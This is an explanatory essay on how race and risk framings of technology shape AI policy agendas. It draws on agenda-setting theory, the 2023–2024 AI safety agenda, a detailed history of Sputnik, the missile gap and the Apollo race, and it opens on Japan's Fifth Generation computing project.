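# Crisis framings of technological races and how they reshape AI policy agendas

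## What race framings, focusing events and policy agendas are

A technological race, in the political sense, is a contest between countries or companies to be first with a technology or to have more of it. Whether a race is going on depends partly on the facts and partly on how officials, journalists and executives choose to describe a new technology, because governments then act on those descriptions.

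When a Chinese company releases a strong AI model, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025, one American might call the release a defeat for the United States because it narrows the country's lead. Another might call the model one more powerful system that nobody fully understands, including its builders, and add that the builders' nationality does little to change that. Both descriptions can be consistent with the same facts about the model.

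Calling the release a defeat is an example of race framing, which presents the development of a technology as a contest between rivals that one side will win and the other lose. Risk framing presents the same development as a source of harm to everyone, whoever builds it, as when the release is described as one more dangerous system. The two framings suggest different policies. If the problem is a shrinking lead, the obvious remedies are more money, fewer rules for domestic companies and tighter export controls (legal limits on selling goods abroad, here mostly advanced chips for China). The remedies for a dangerous system are testing before release, requirements to report what goes wrong, and some sort of understanding with China, which people mainly worried about losing to China will see as counterproductive.

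Senator Ted Cruz's announcement of a 2025 Senate hearing on "Winning the AI Race" is a clear example of race framing. He said the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, not to load developers with European-style regulations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him to illustrate a common argument in Washington that the race justifies light regulation.

The word "race" is a poor test of which framing someone is using. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write about racing throughout *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but they use risk framing, since they fear "a race that all humanity could lose".

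The two framings also don't cover the whole debate. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three camps in 2025: people who warn of human extinction, accelerationists who regard regulation as a threat to innovation and geopolitical advantage, and critical scholars concerned with present-day surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. They read only one manifesto from each camp, so their comparison shows that the camps differ but not how many people are in them. They also claim that all three camps tend to treat the path of the technology as already settled, which leaves less for policy to decide.

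### How a problem reaches officials

A policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials give serious attention at a given time. The list is short because officials have limited time, so people who want action on different problems compete for a place on it. Most of what follows draws on four theories of how a problem gets onto the list or stays off it.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the theory of focusing events, sudden and striking events that draw public and official attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that their political effects differed. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the damage was visible on television, and the outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island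 nuclear plant caused much less visible damage and happened when the debate over nuclear power was already polarised, and on Birkland's account it had less political effect. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) adds that interest groups mobilise in the weeks after an event, some trying to expand the issue and others trying to contain it.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon asked a wider question about why a government takes up an idea in one year when the idea has been available for ten. He described three streams that run more or less separately. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to regard as needing action. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked out, often long before anyone asked for them. The political stream contains elections, the national mood and the balance of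 power in the legislature. Suppose a bridge collapses, engineers have had a plan for regular inspections for years, and a governor has just won office by promising to fix the roads. The three streams then meet for a few months, a period Kingdon called a policy window. Somebody still has to join the streams before the window closes, and that person usually already has a proposal and is looking for a problem to attach it to.

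Kingdon's model explains change better than it explains the long periods when policy stays the same. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) pairs it with the work of Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who in 1993 described "policy monopolies", stable arrangements in which the same people control both how everyone defines an issue and who takes part in deciding it. Policy then changes little for years, until the monopoly breaks down. A new definition of the issue is one thing that can break it, so a fight over framing may matter more than it seems to at the time.

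*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory of securitisation. Securitisation is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. For example, a minister might declare that a foreign company's telephone equipment endangers the nation and ask for power to ban it without the usual hearings. In the theory's terms, this is only a securitising move. The equipment becomes a security issue, outside ordinary politics, only if parliament and the public accept the claim. This condition is easy to forget when reading political speeches about AI, many of which are securitising moves whose success nobody has checked.

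These theories fit a rival's technical success a little awkwardly. Birkland's disasters cause visible damage, but a new AI model harms nobody on the day of its release, or at least not visibly. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* allows for such a case, because its focusing events can reveal potential future harms as well as current ones, but somebody then has to explain what the future harm is. A competitive shock is a sudden achievement by a rival that people widely take to show that their own side is losing its lead. The standard example is the Soviet satellite of 1957, hence the phrase "Sputnik moment". The harm in such a shock is the lost lead, which an observer sees only after accepting that there was a contest. Someone who frames a rival's new AI model as a risk will point to a different harm and want a different policy window. Securitisation can serve either framing, because human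 extinction is also a threat to survival.

### Three kinds of race

"AI race" can mean at least three things. A race to invent is a contest to build something first, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. It more or less ends when someone succeeds. A race to adopt is a contest over diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. This race has no end point, and a country can do well with someone else's invention, especially if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. An arms race is a build-up of military power in which each state arms because the other does. It arises from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind.

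People easily switch between these meanings because the same system can be relevant to all of them. A model that drafts invoices for a small firm may also help a laboratory write its successor and help an army find vulnerabilities in enemy software. *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023), a review of national AI strategies and other policy documents for the London policy institute Chatham House, found a common assumption that states must "develop and deploy AI more widely and more quickly" than others to succeed in power competition. This assumption combines the three meanings, since developing AI is invention, deploying it widely is adoption, and power competition includes the military. Holland Michel counters that haste may hinder adopting AI in ways that serve the common good, though one could accept this point about adoption and still think that a country should hurry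 to invent.

Shifting between meanings of "race" is useful to anyone who wants to create urgency. An argument for faster AI adoption in hospitals sounds more urgent if listeners are partly thinking about missiles. The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the AI Race", did not specify in its title which race it meant. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* objects to the whole concept because it presents a technology that needs cooperation as zero-sum, meaning that any gain for one side is a loss for the other.

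Scholars have tried to describe the competition over AI more precisely. In *AGI*, a set of slides, the Cambridge AI risk researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) stressed that the competitions for research talent, business applications, emerging markets and military uses were different contests. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, argue that the arms-race metaphor misrepresents the competition, and they propose "geopolitical innovation race" instead. The research behind their proposal, which PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* summarises, found economic and security interests mixed with a desire for status, and opportunities for cross-border cooperation that states seldom use. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) keeps the military sense but describes several overlapping competitions, in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare,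 each of which AI intensifies.

Analysts disagree about whether the AI contest rewards speed, and better terminology does not settle the question. *The Great AI Game*, an analysis by oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, argues that AI really is "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, while no other state can realistically hope for independent control of every layer of the technology. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish competitor. She acknowledges that the people involved say they are racing and behave as if they were, but compares them to a group of chess champions playing aggressively, which looks like a tournament but may not be one. The disagreement depends on what the winner gets. If the winner can control the resulting system, speed may be worthwhile. If there is a good chance that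 the winner cannot, arriving first is much less attractive. Race framing tends to assume that the winner will have control.

### Rhetoric and race in 2018

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), both at Cambridge, gave an early statement of the problem in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a five-page paper they wrote in November 2017. In July of that year the Chinese government had published a plan to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI, and in September Vladimir Putin had told schoolchildren that whoever led in the field would rule the world. The paper treated the race narrative and an actual competitive race as separate sources of danger. They thought the narrative reflected real shifts, with companies competing for a limited pool of researchers and states announcing ambitions for global leadership. The dangers they named included corner-cutting on safety and governance and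 a greater chance of conflict.

Race rhetoric and actual racing are worth separating because they do damage in different ways. An actual race does its damage through incentives, whatever anybody calls the situation. A laboratory that spends six months on testing may lose those months to a rival that does not. Race rhetoric can do damage even when no race is under way. It makes caution look like disloyalty, and it can start a race by giving the other country a reason to believe that it is already in one and should compete. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same worry from a 2026 collection of Cambridge essays, which describes the framing as powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself.

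Real races and race rhetoric also need different remedies. In a real race, governments need agreements they can verify, so that neither side loses by slowing down. If the problem is rhetoric, it may help simply to talk differently. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what researchers could do and looked for framings that would encourage collaboration. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their paper but doesn't keep the distinction, concluding that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. That may well be right, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to negotiate a treaty or change how they talk about AI.

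There is still disagreement about how much of the US–China race was narrative. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race began as a fiction and largely remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and the stronger versions of the story circulate almost only in the West. Rendall and colleagues say more cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Both views are compatible with serious competition over chips, markets or weapons.

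### The risk agenda at the end of 2024

For about two years before DeepSeek's release, risk framing did unusually well. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter on AI development. Its signatories complained of an "out-of-control race" between companies and asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which made it harder for officials to dismiss the idea as fringe.

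Catastrophic risk is the possibility of mass harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) listed the "AI race" among the sources of such harm, because nations and companies that feel they must build quickly to survive will neglect risks that everyone shares. In this literature, the race was therefore a contributor to catastrophic risk, and winning it was not a solution.

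On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. It imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for mobilising industry, so here exceptional powers served a risk framing. Two days later the British government opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging AI's potential for catastrophic harm. That week Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body to test frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time). Other countries followed, and an international network of these institutes, which did not include China, first met in San Francisco in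 November 2024.

Some critics thought this agenda had crowded out existing problems. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains that governments were convening taskforces and drafting templates for hypothetical systems while the laws on workplace protection and algorithmic surveillance fell behind. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objects that if people hear that AI is an all-powerful machine, nations will compete to have it. This seems at least half right. Anyone who believes a technology could overturn the world order has reason both to fear it and to want it first, and an official may take from the message only the reason to want it first.

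The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the assumptions behind such a race are also reasons to avoid it. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, a state that sees its rival about to succeed has a strong reason to strike or sabotage first, which could lead to great power conflict. The paper argues that the same assumptions also imply a risk of losing control over the systems and of undermining liberal democracy.

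Before the later reversal, risk framing had produced a summit series, new public bodies and one reporting rule for American developers, but this agenda was weakly established. The Bletchley declaration was not binding, the British and American institutes had no power to stop a release, and a new president could revoke the executive order on his first day.

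## How Sputnik became a crisis and what it changed

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It was a metal sphere about 58 centimetres across and weighed 184 pounds. It carried a radio transmitter, which beeped for three weeks until the batteries ran down, but no camera or weapon.

The rocket that launched Sputnik mattered more than the satellite because it was a version of the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet news agency had already announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August, but that announcement caused much less of a stir in the United States. Militarily, Sputnik added little to the August announcement, except that it made the claim much harder to dismiss as a boast.

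### What Eisenhower knew

The launch did not surprise President Dwight Eisenhower. In November 1956 his intelligence agencies had estimated that the Soviets could orbit a satellite at any time after November 1957, and *Declassified documents say U.S. knew Sputnik was soon to orbit* (Riechmann, 2017) reports that he knew a launch was possible by the end of 1957. He also had photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that had been crossing the Soviet Union since 1956, flying too high for Soviet fighters to reach. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection published by the CIA, describes a flight that found the Soviet ICBM test range in Kazakhstan on 5 August 1957, and another that photographed it from directly overhead two days after the August announcement.

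The National Security Council (1957) discussed Sputnik fairly calmly on 10 October. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, said that launching first had never been a major objective of the American satellite programme. One objective was to establish that satellites could pass over other countries without permission, which Eisenhower wanted because he was planning spy satellites. Quarles pointed out that Sputnik had flown over practically every nation and nobody had protested.

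At the meeting, Arthur Larson, the head of the US Information Agency, did suggest a race. He asked whether the country should plan to win the next breakthrough, perhaps a manned satellite or a trip to the Moon. Eisenhower replied that the United States couldn't set up a vast research programme in areas it knew nothing about and then try to outdo the Russians in every part of it. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, had already warned against drawing all of American science into a race. Eisenhower told the group to stand by the existing satellite plan when Congress and the press asked about it.

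Eisenhower had less success with the public. In *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1957), he told reporters on 9 October that the satellite and the Soviet missile were "related only indirectly". He also said that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air", and that nobody had ever suggested a race to him, apart from some talk of a psychological advantage in going first. NASA's history of that month calls his failure to appreciate the psychological side his greatest error. That seems fair, but some of the best evidence for his confidence came from U-2 flights that he couldn't mention.

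He was also a little less relaxed than he sounded. On 8 October he had asked for an Army rocket, the Jupiter-C, as a second route to orbit, although the order took a month to reach the Army's engineers in Alabama. The same day, the secretary of state sent the White House press secretary reassuring language about the satellite (*John Foster Dulles to James C. Hagerty*, 1957). The administration had expected the launch but not how much concern would follow.

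### Sputnik 2, the Gaither report and Vanguard

On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, whose payload, including a dog called Laika, weighed 1,118 pounds, about six times as much as the first satellite. Soviet engineers had assembled it in a hurry, partly from a capsule designed for short rocket flights. Americans could not know that, and the weight suggested that the Soviets had a very powerful missile.

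Four days later a committee under H. Rowan Gaither gave Eisenhower a secret report. He had appointed the committee in the spring to study fallout shelters, but its members also warned that a Soviet missile attack might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. They recommended roughly $44 billion of extra spending over five years, when the annual defence budget was about $40 billion. Eisenhower rejected most of the programme. In December the *Washington Post* published an account of the report, which allowed his critics to claim that he had been hiding bad news.

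Vanguard, the Navy's satellite project, failed between the report and the leak. Its director had described the December launch to the National Security Council as a test, but by 6 December reporters and television cameras were at Cape Canaveral to see the American answer to Sputnik. The rocket rose about four feet, fell back and exploded, and newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik".

The Army put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958 with a Jupiter-C rocket. It could probably have launched a satellite with the Jupiter-C in 1956 if the administration had allowed it. So the Soviet lead in satellites, unlike the lead in heavy rockets, resulted partly from an American choice about priorities.

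### How alarmed the public was

In the familiar account, Sputnik panicked Americans and forced the government to respond. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* describes a "Pearl Harbor" effect on public opinion but calls the technological gap an illusion.

Polls from the time don't fit this very well. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) summarises a talk in which the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them a year after the launch. Only half of the people Gallup polled in Washington and Chicago saw Sputnik as a blow to American prestige, and 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance. Opinion Research Corporation found that 13 per cent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. In Baltimore,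 about 17 per cent of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the figure hardly changed after weeks of newspaper explanations.

Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it was in Washington, where officials assumed that heavy newspaper coverage meant the public was frightened. The coverage varied a good deal. The *New York Times* gave the launch a three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran a short article on its third page, in a week when the local baseball team was playing in the World Series.

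These were scattered polls with differently worded questions, and they don't show indifference. Nearly half of respondents thought the country was behind (36 per cent) or dangerously behind (13 per cent). Some of the calm came from ignorance. In Minnesota 65 per cent of respondents believed that the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one, but it took almost four months. Samuel Lubell, a political analyst who interviewed voters, thought that people in New Jersey had misgivings beneath their apparent unconcern. But none of this looks like a mass panic that left officials with no choice.

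Yanek Mieczkowski's *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment*, as summarised in The Space Review, finds little public panic just after the launch and argues that Eisenhower had deliberately put missiles and spy satellites ahead of being first in orbit. Robert Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993) largely defends Eisenhower's judgement of the military balance but faults him for failing to persuade the country of it. Walter McDougall's *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985) describes a "media riot", but McDougall thinks the consequences were profound because Sputnik persuaded American leaders that the state should organise technological change, much as the Soviet state did.

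### Who turned the launch into a crisis

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning an investigation the night he heard about Sputnik, one of his aides later said. Two weeks later another aide, George Reedy, passed on advice that the issue, if handled properly, would "blast the Republicans out of the water" and make Johnson president. It would also unify the Democrats, who badly needed a subject other than civil rights. The party's northern and southern wings were bitterly divided over school integration, which Eisenhower had just sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce.

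Johnson needed a forum, and in Space Settlement Institute's *George Reedy Interview* (1992), Reedy recalled that Senator Richard Russell let him use the Preparedness Subcommittee, a Korean War body that had been defunct for years. The hearings opened on 25 November, and according to NASA's *60 years ago* they ran for six weeks and produced more than 1,300 pages of testimony from 73 expert witnesses. Time's *National Affairs* reported Johnson's opening statement that "our supremacy and even our equality has been challenged". The first witness, Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, gave a gloomy estimate of American strength. By January Johnson was explicitly framing space as a race, telling Senate Democrats that whoever won control of it would have "total control over the earth".

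The press created much of the urgency. In October, Time's *Defense* described "a suddenly fretful and frustrated people" and an enemy with exclusive command of space flight. The editor of *Aviation Week*, an aerospace trade magazine, called the technological race perhaps the most significant event of the age and attacked leaders who made decisions "in an ivory tower or on a golf course".

The armed services had programmes to promote. In 1956 the Pentagon had limited the Army to operating missiles with ranges up to about 200 miles, which left its rocket team in Alabama with an uncertain future. On the night of 4 October the team's technical director, Wernher von Braun, was at a reception with Neil McElroy, who was about to become secretary of defense, and told him that the Army could orbit a satellite in 60 days. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and claimed space as an extension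 of the air.

Scientists wanted research money and a voice in the White House, and on 7 November Eisenhower appointed James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his first full-time science adviser. Proposals for federal aid to schools had failed for years over segregation, church schools and fear of federal control, but educators had a bill more or less ready when Sputnik was launched. Representative Carl Elliott had been holding hearings on student aid, and the administration was working on its own scholarship plan. After the launch Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk, urged Senator Lister Hill to present education as a matter of defence, and later took credit for putting "defense" in the title of the resulting act. Kingdon's model fits this episode well.

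The reaction at home also hurt the United States abroad. United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), written within two weeks of the launch, found that American prestige had been severely damaged and that allies worried about the military balance. They were worried partly because they could see near-hysteria in the United States. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* notes that Soviet leaders were unenthusiastic at first and argues that the American reaction resembled the Soviet one in significant ways. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* gave the launch modest space on the first day, then far more once its editors had seen the response in the West.

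### What followed, and what was already under way

Within a year of the launch the US government had created two new agencies and passed a large education act.

| Measure | Date | Money | Position before Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplementary defence funds, mostly for missiles and bomber protection | Early 1958 | About $1.3 billion | ICBMs had held top priority since 1955 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon office for advanced research, later DARPA | February 1958 | About $520 million to begin with | Each service ran its own projects |
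| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Act in July 1958, opening on 1 October | Inherited a budget of about $100 million a year, then grew quickly | A civilian aeronautics committee dated from 1915 |
| National Defense Education Act | September 1958 | About $1 billion over four years | Student aid proposals existed but lacked votes |
| National Science Foundation, which funds university research | Fiscal year 1959 | $134 million, almost $100 million more than the year before | The foundation dated from 1950 |

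Sputnik mattered more to some of these measures than to others. It is hard to imagine Congress creating NASA in 1958 without it. Eisenhower had not wanted a large space agency, and he insisted on a civilian one partly to keep the armed services from running the space programme. The crisis also determined when ARPA was created, because it made the services' competing satellite projects look like a national failure. The education act probably would not have passed Congress without Sputnik, although its contents did not depend on it.

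The United States would have had a missile force without Sputnik, since the Atlas and Titan ICBMs and the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris were all under development before October 1957. Sputnik changed the pace and quantity. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that received first or faster funding at the same time. Eisenhower also approved Corona, the CIA's spy satellite project, in February 1958, but the Air Force had already been working on reconnaissance satellites for several years.

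### The missile gap

The most expensive part of the reaction to Sputnik concerned a "missile gap" that did not exist. Around 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, or soon would be. Satellite photographs later showed how many launchers the Soviets had, so this is one of the few technological scares where the size of the error is known.

The forecast began with aircraft, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint. In the mid-1950s Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to be able to destroy a long list of targets in the United States, and American targeting studies suggested that this would take about 500 long-range bombers. American observers counted 28 of the new Soviet bombers flying at an air show in July 1955, and the analysts supposed that about twice as many existed. They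 then estimated the floor space of the Moscow factory, assumed two shifts of workers and a "learning curve" of rising efficiency, and added a second factory that nobody had seen. This gave them an estimate of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s.

CIA economists found the mistake in the aircraft's tail numbers. The Air Force's calculation depended on production in batches of ten, but the photographs showed numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, and never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was making batches of five. The agencies could have reconsidered what the Soviets were trying to do, but because of Sputnik, they could keep their assumption about Soviet aims and change the weapon. In Kaplan's account, the Air Force "essentially changed 'bombers' to 'ICBMs'" and kept the number 500.

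Accounts differ on when the 500 missiles were supposed to be ready. Kaplan gives the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 if the Soviets hurried. Howard Stoertz, an analyst who had worked on the estimates, gives mid-1960 to mid-1961 in a paper included in CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970). By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast and were counting launchers, because stored missiles are not ready to fire. An internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, also in Bird and Bird, compares that forecast with the number of launchers that later analysis established.

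| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

The joint forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was too high by a factor of 35 to 50, even after the agencies had cut it. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Stoertz's paper concludes that Soviet leaders decided sometime in 1958 to build only a few and wait for better models. American analysts saw the missile fly well in tests and expected the Soviets to deploy it in large numbers.

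The estimators did not revise their figures when they found no firm evidence of deployment, because U-2 flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union. As Stoertz put it, they concluded that the lack of such evidence did not mean that no missiles had been deployed. That was reasonable for a while, but in 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected sites and could not confirm any operational ICBMs outside the test range. Another CIA analyst calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, who would have been hard to miss. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, said the missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

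Institutional interest also pushed the estimates up. The Air Force, which would build the American missiles, made the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, used the same data to forecast 50 Soviet missiles for mid-1961. That was much closer but still far too high, so interest cannot be the whole explanation. British analysts with very similar raw intelligence estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately, which suggests that the Americans' assumptions about Soviet aims caused much of the error.

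People with something to gain brought the forecasts into politics. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile, and had been an assistant to Senator Stuart Symington, who wanted to be president. In 1958 Lanphier told Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. They met with Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, who told them that the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. Lanphier objected that six tests could not lead to hundreds of operational missiles by 1961, because Convair needed at least 20 tests before a missile was reliable. He was right that the test count and the forecast were inconsistent, but he concluded that the count was wrong, when the error was in the forecast.

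Eisenhower resisted the alarm more easily than most because he had asked an aide to find out why the bomber gap had vanished, and he knew how analysts had produced the earlier estimate. Congress did not know this or about the U-2. When the administration lowered its forecasts in January 1960, explaining that it now judged what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do, Johnson called Dulles before the Senate to ask why the "yardstick" had changed. The correction looked like manipulation, which made further corrections harder.

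John F. Kennedy had been warning about the missile gap since 1958 and used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. Whether he believed in it is uncertain. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Dulles briefed him for over two hours on 23 July 1960, including on Soviet missiles. Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, and Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. Kennedy therefore knew something of the intelligence, but it was still in dispute, and Day allows that he could legitimately have sided with the Air Force.

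The first fully successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. Over the next year, Corona photographed the areas where missiles might have been, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the Soviet claims were a bluff. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers, which was still too high. The United States had deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, and any gap was in its favour by 1961 at the latest.

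By then Kennedy had already sped up Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and Minuteman, a new ICBM kept in underground silos. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 missiles on Polaris submarines. Eisenhower had started both programmes, so the missile gap was only part of the cause, but it made a smaller force politically difficult. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that when Kennedy's advisers argued for a few hundred Minuteman missiles, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that about 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". The United States deployed most of the missiles after the end of 1961, by which time officials knew the gap was false. The Soviets then built a large force of their own, and by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States.

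### The decision to go to the Moon

Eisenhower never accepted that the United States had to match every Soviet achievement in space. In December 1960 his science advisers estimated that a Moon landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, and he declined to approve one. Kennedy was also cautious at first. In March 1961 he postponed a decision on Apollo, NASA's proposed successor to its first manned spacecraft.

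On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the earth. Five days later American-backed Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs and quickly failed. On 20 April Kennedy asked Johnson, now his vice president, to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". Von Braun advised that the Soviets' existing rockets gave them an advantage in most nearer goals, but a Moon landing needed a much larger rocket that neither side had, so the United States could start roughly level. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

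The United States thus chose a contest that it expected to win. The Soviet leaders did not formally commit to a manned Moon landing until August 1964, so for some years the United States was competing mostly with its own idea of what they were doing. In a taped meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's administrator that beating the Soviets justified the spending, and that otherwise he was "not that interested in space".

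NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at about $5.9 billion, or 4.4 per cent of all federal spending. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society calculated from the agency's accounts that the lunar programme cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or roughly $257 billion in 2020 dollars. Yet polls collected by the historian Roger Launius show that for most of the 1960s, more Americans thought Apollo was not worth the cost than thought it was. When two astronauts landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, NASA's budget had been falling for three years, and its share of federal spending had dropped to about half the peak.

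### Cooperation during the rivalry

At the October 1957 meeting of the National Security Council, Quarles reported that the Soviets had already proposed carrying American instruments on one of their satellites. He thought the United States would lose more than it gained because its instruments were better, and said the inclination was to find a good reason to refuse.

Kennedy raised the idea of going to the Moon together when he met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, days after his speech to Congress. Khrushchev declined. In 1962 the two countries made a smaller agreement to share weather data and cooperate on a few other scientific projects. On 20 September 1963 Kennedy publicly proposed a joint lunar expedition at the United Nations. The two countries had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the year before and had just signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, and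 Apollo was becoming expensive.

The Soviet government gave no formal answer. On 12 November Kennedy told NASA to develop proposals for cooperation, including on lunar landings, but he died ten days later. Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint manned landing without congressional approval. Khrushchev's son Sergei said in the 1990s that his father had been coming round to the idea, but this is one man's recollection more than 30 years later. Even if he was right, the two militaries would have had to show each other some of their best rocket technology.

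The superpowers found it easier to agree on limits than to share a space programme. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967, during the race to the Moon. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and bars countries from claiming the Moon as territory, but it does not ban missiles that only pass through space. The superpowers gave up little, because a bomb in orbit was more expensive and less accurate than an ICBM, and each gained some assurance that the other would not put one there. Neither wanted to lose the right to fly satellites over the other's territory, a principle Quarles had credited Sputnik with establishing in 1957.

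The United States and the Soviet Union flew a joint mission only after the race was over. In May 1972 they agreed to dock an Apollo spacecraft with a Soyuz, and their engineers spent three years designing a compatible docking system and learning each other's procedures. The two craft docked in orbit on 17 July 1975, and the crews shook hands through the hatch. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995.

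## Earlier race scares in computing: Japan's Fifth Generation project and AlphaGo

The first race scare over AI came in the early 1980s, when the feared rival was Japan. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign computer scientists to Tokyo and described a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. Engineers usually counted four earlier generations, based in turn on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. MITI called its machine the fifth generation and said it would be able to reason.

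### Japan's plan for a reasoning computer

In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Most programs instead list instructions for the computer to carry out in order. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and a rule defines a grandparent as a parent's parent. The computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent, although nobody typed that in. Each step of this kind is a logical inference. With many thousands of facts and rules, the computer has an enormous number of combinations to try, so the Japanese engineers wanted to split the search among hundreds of processors working in parallel.

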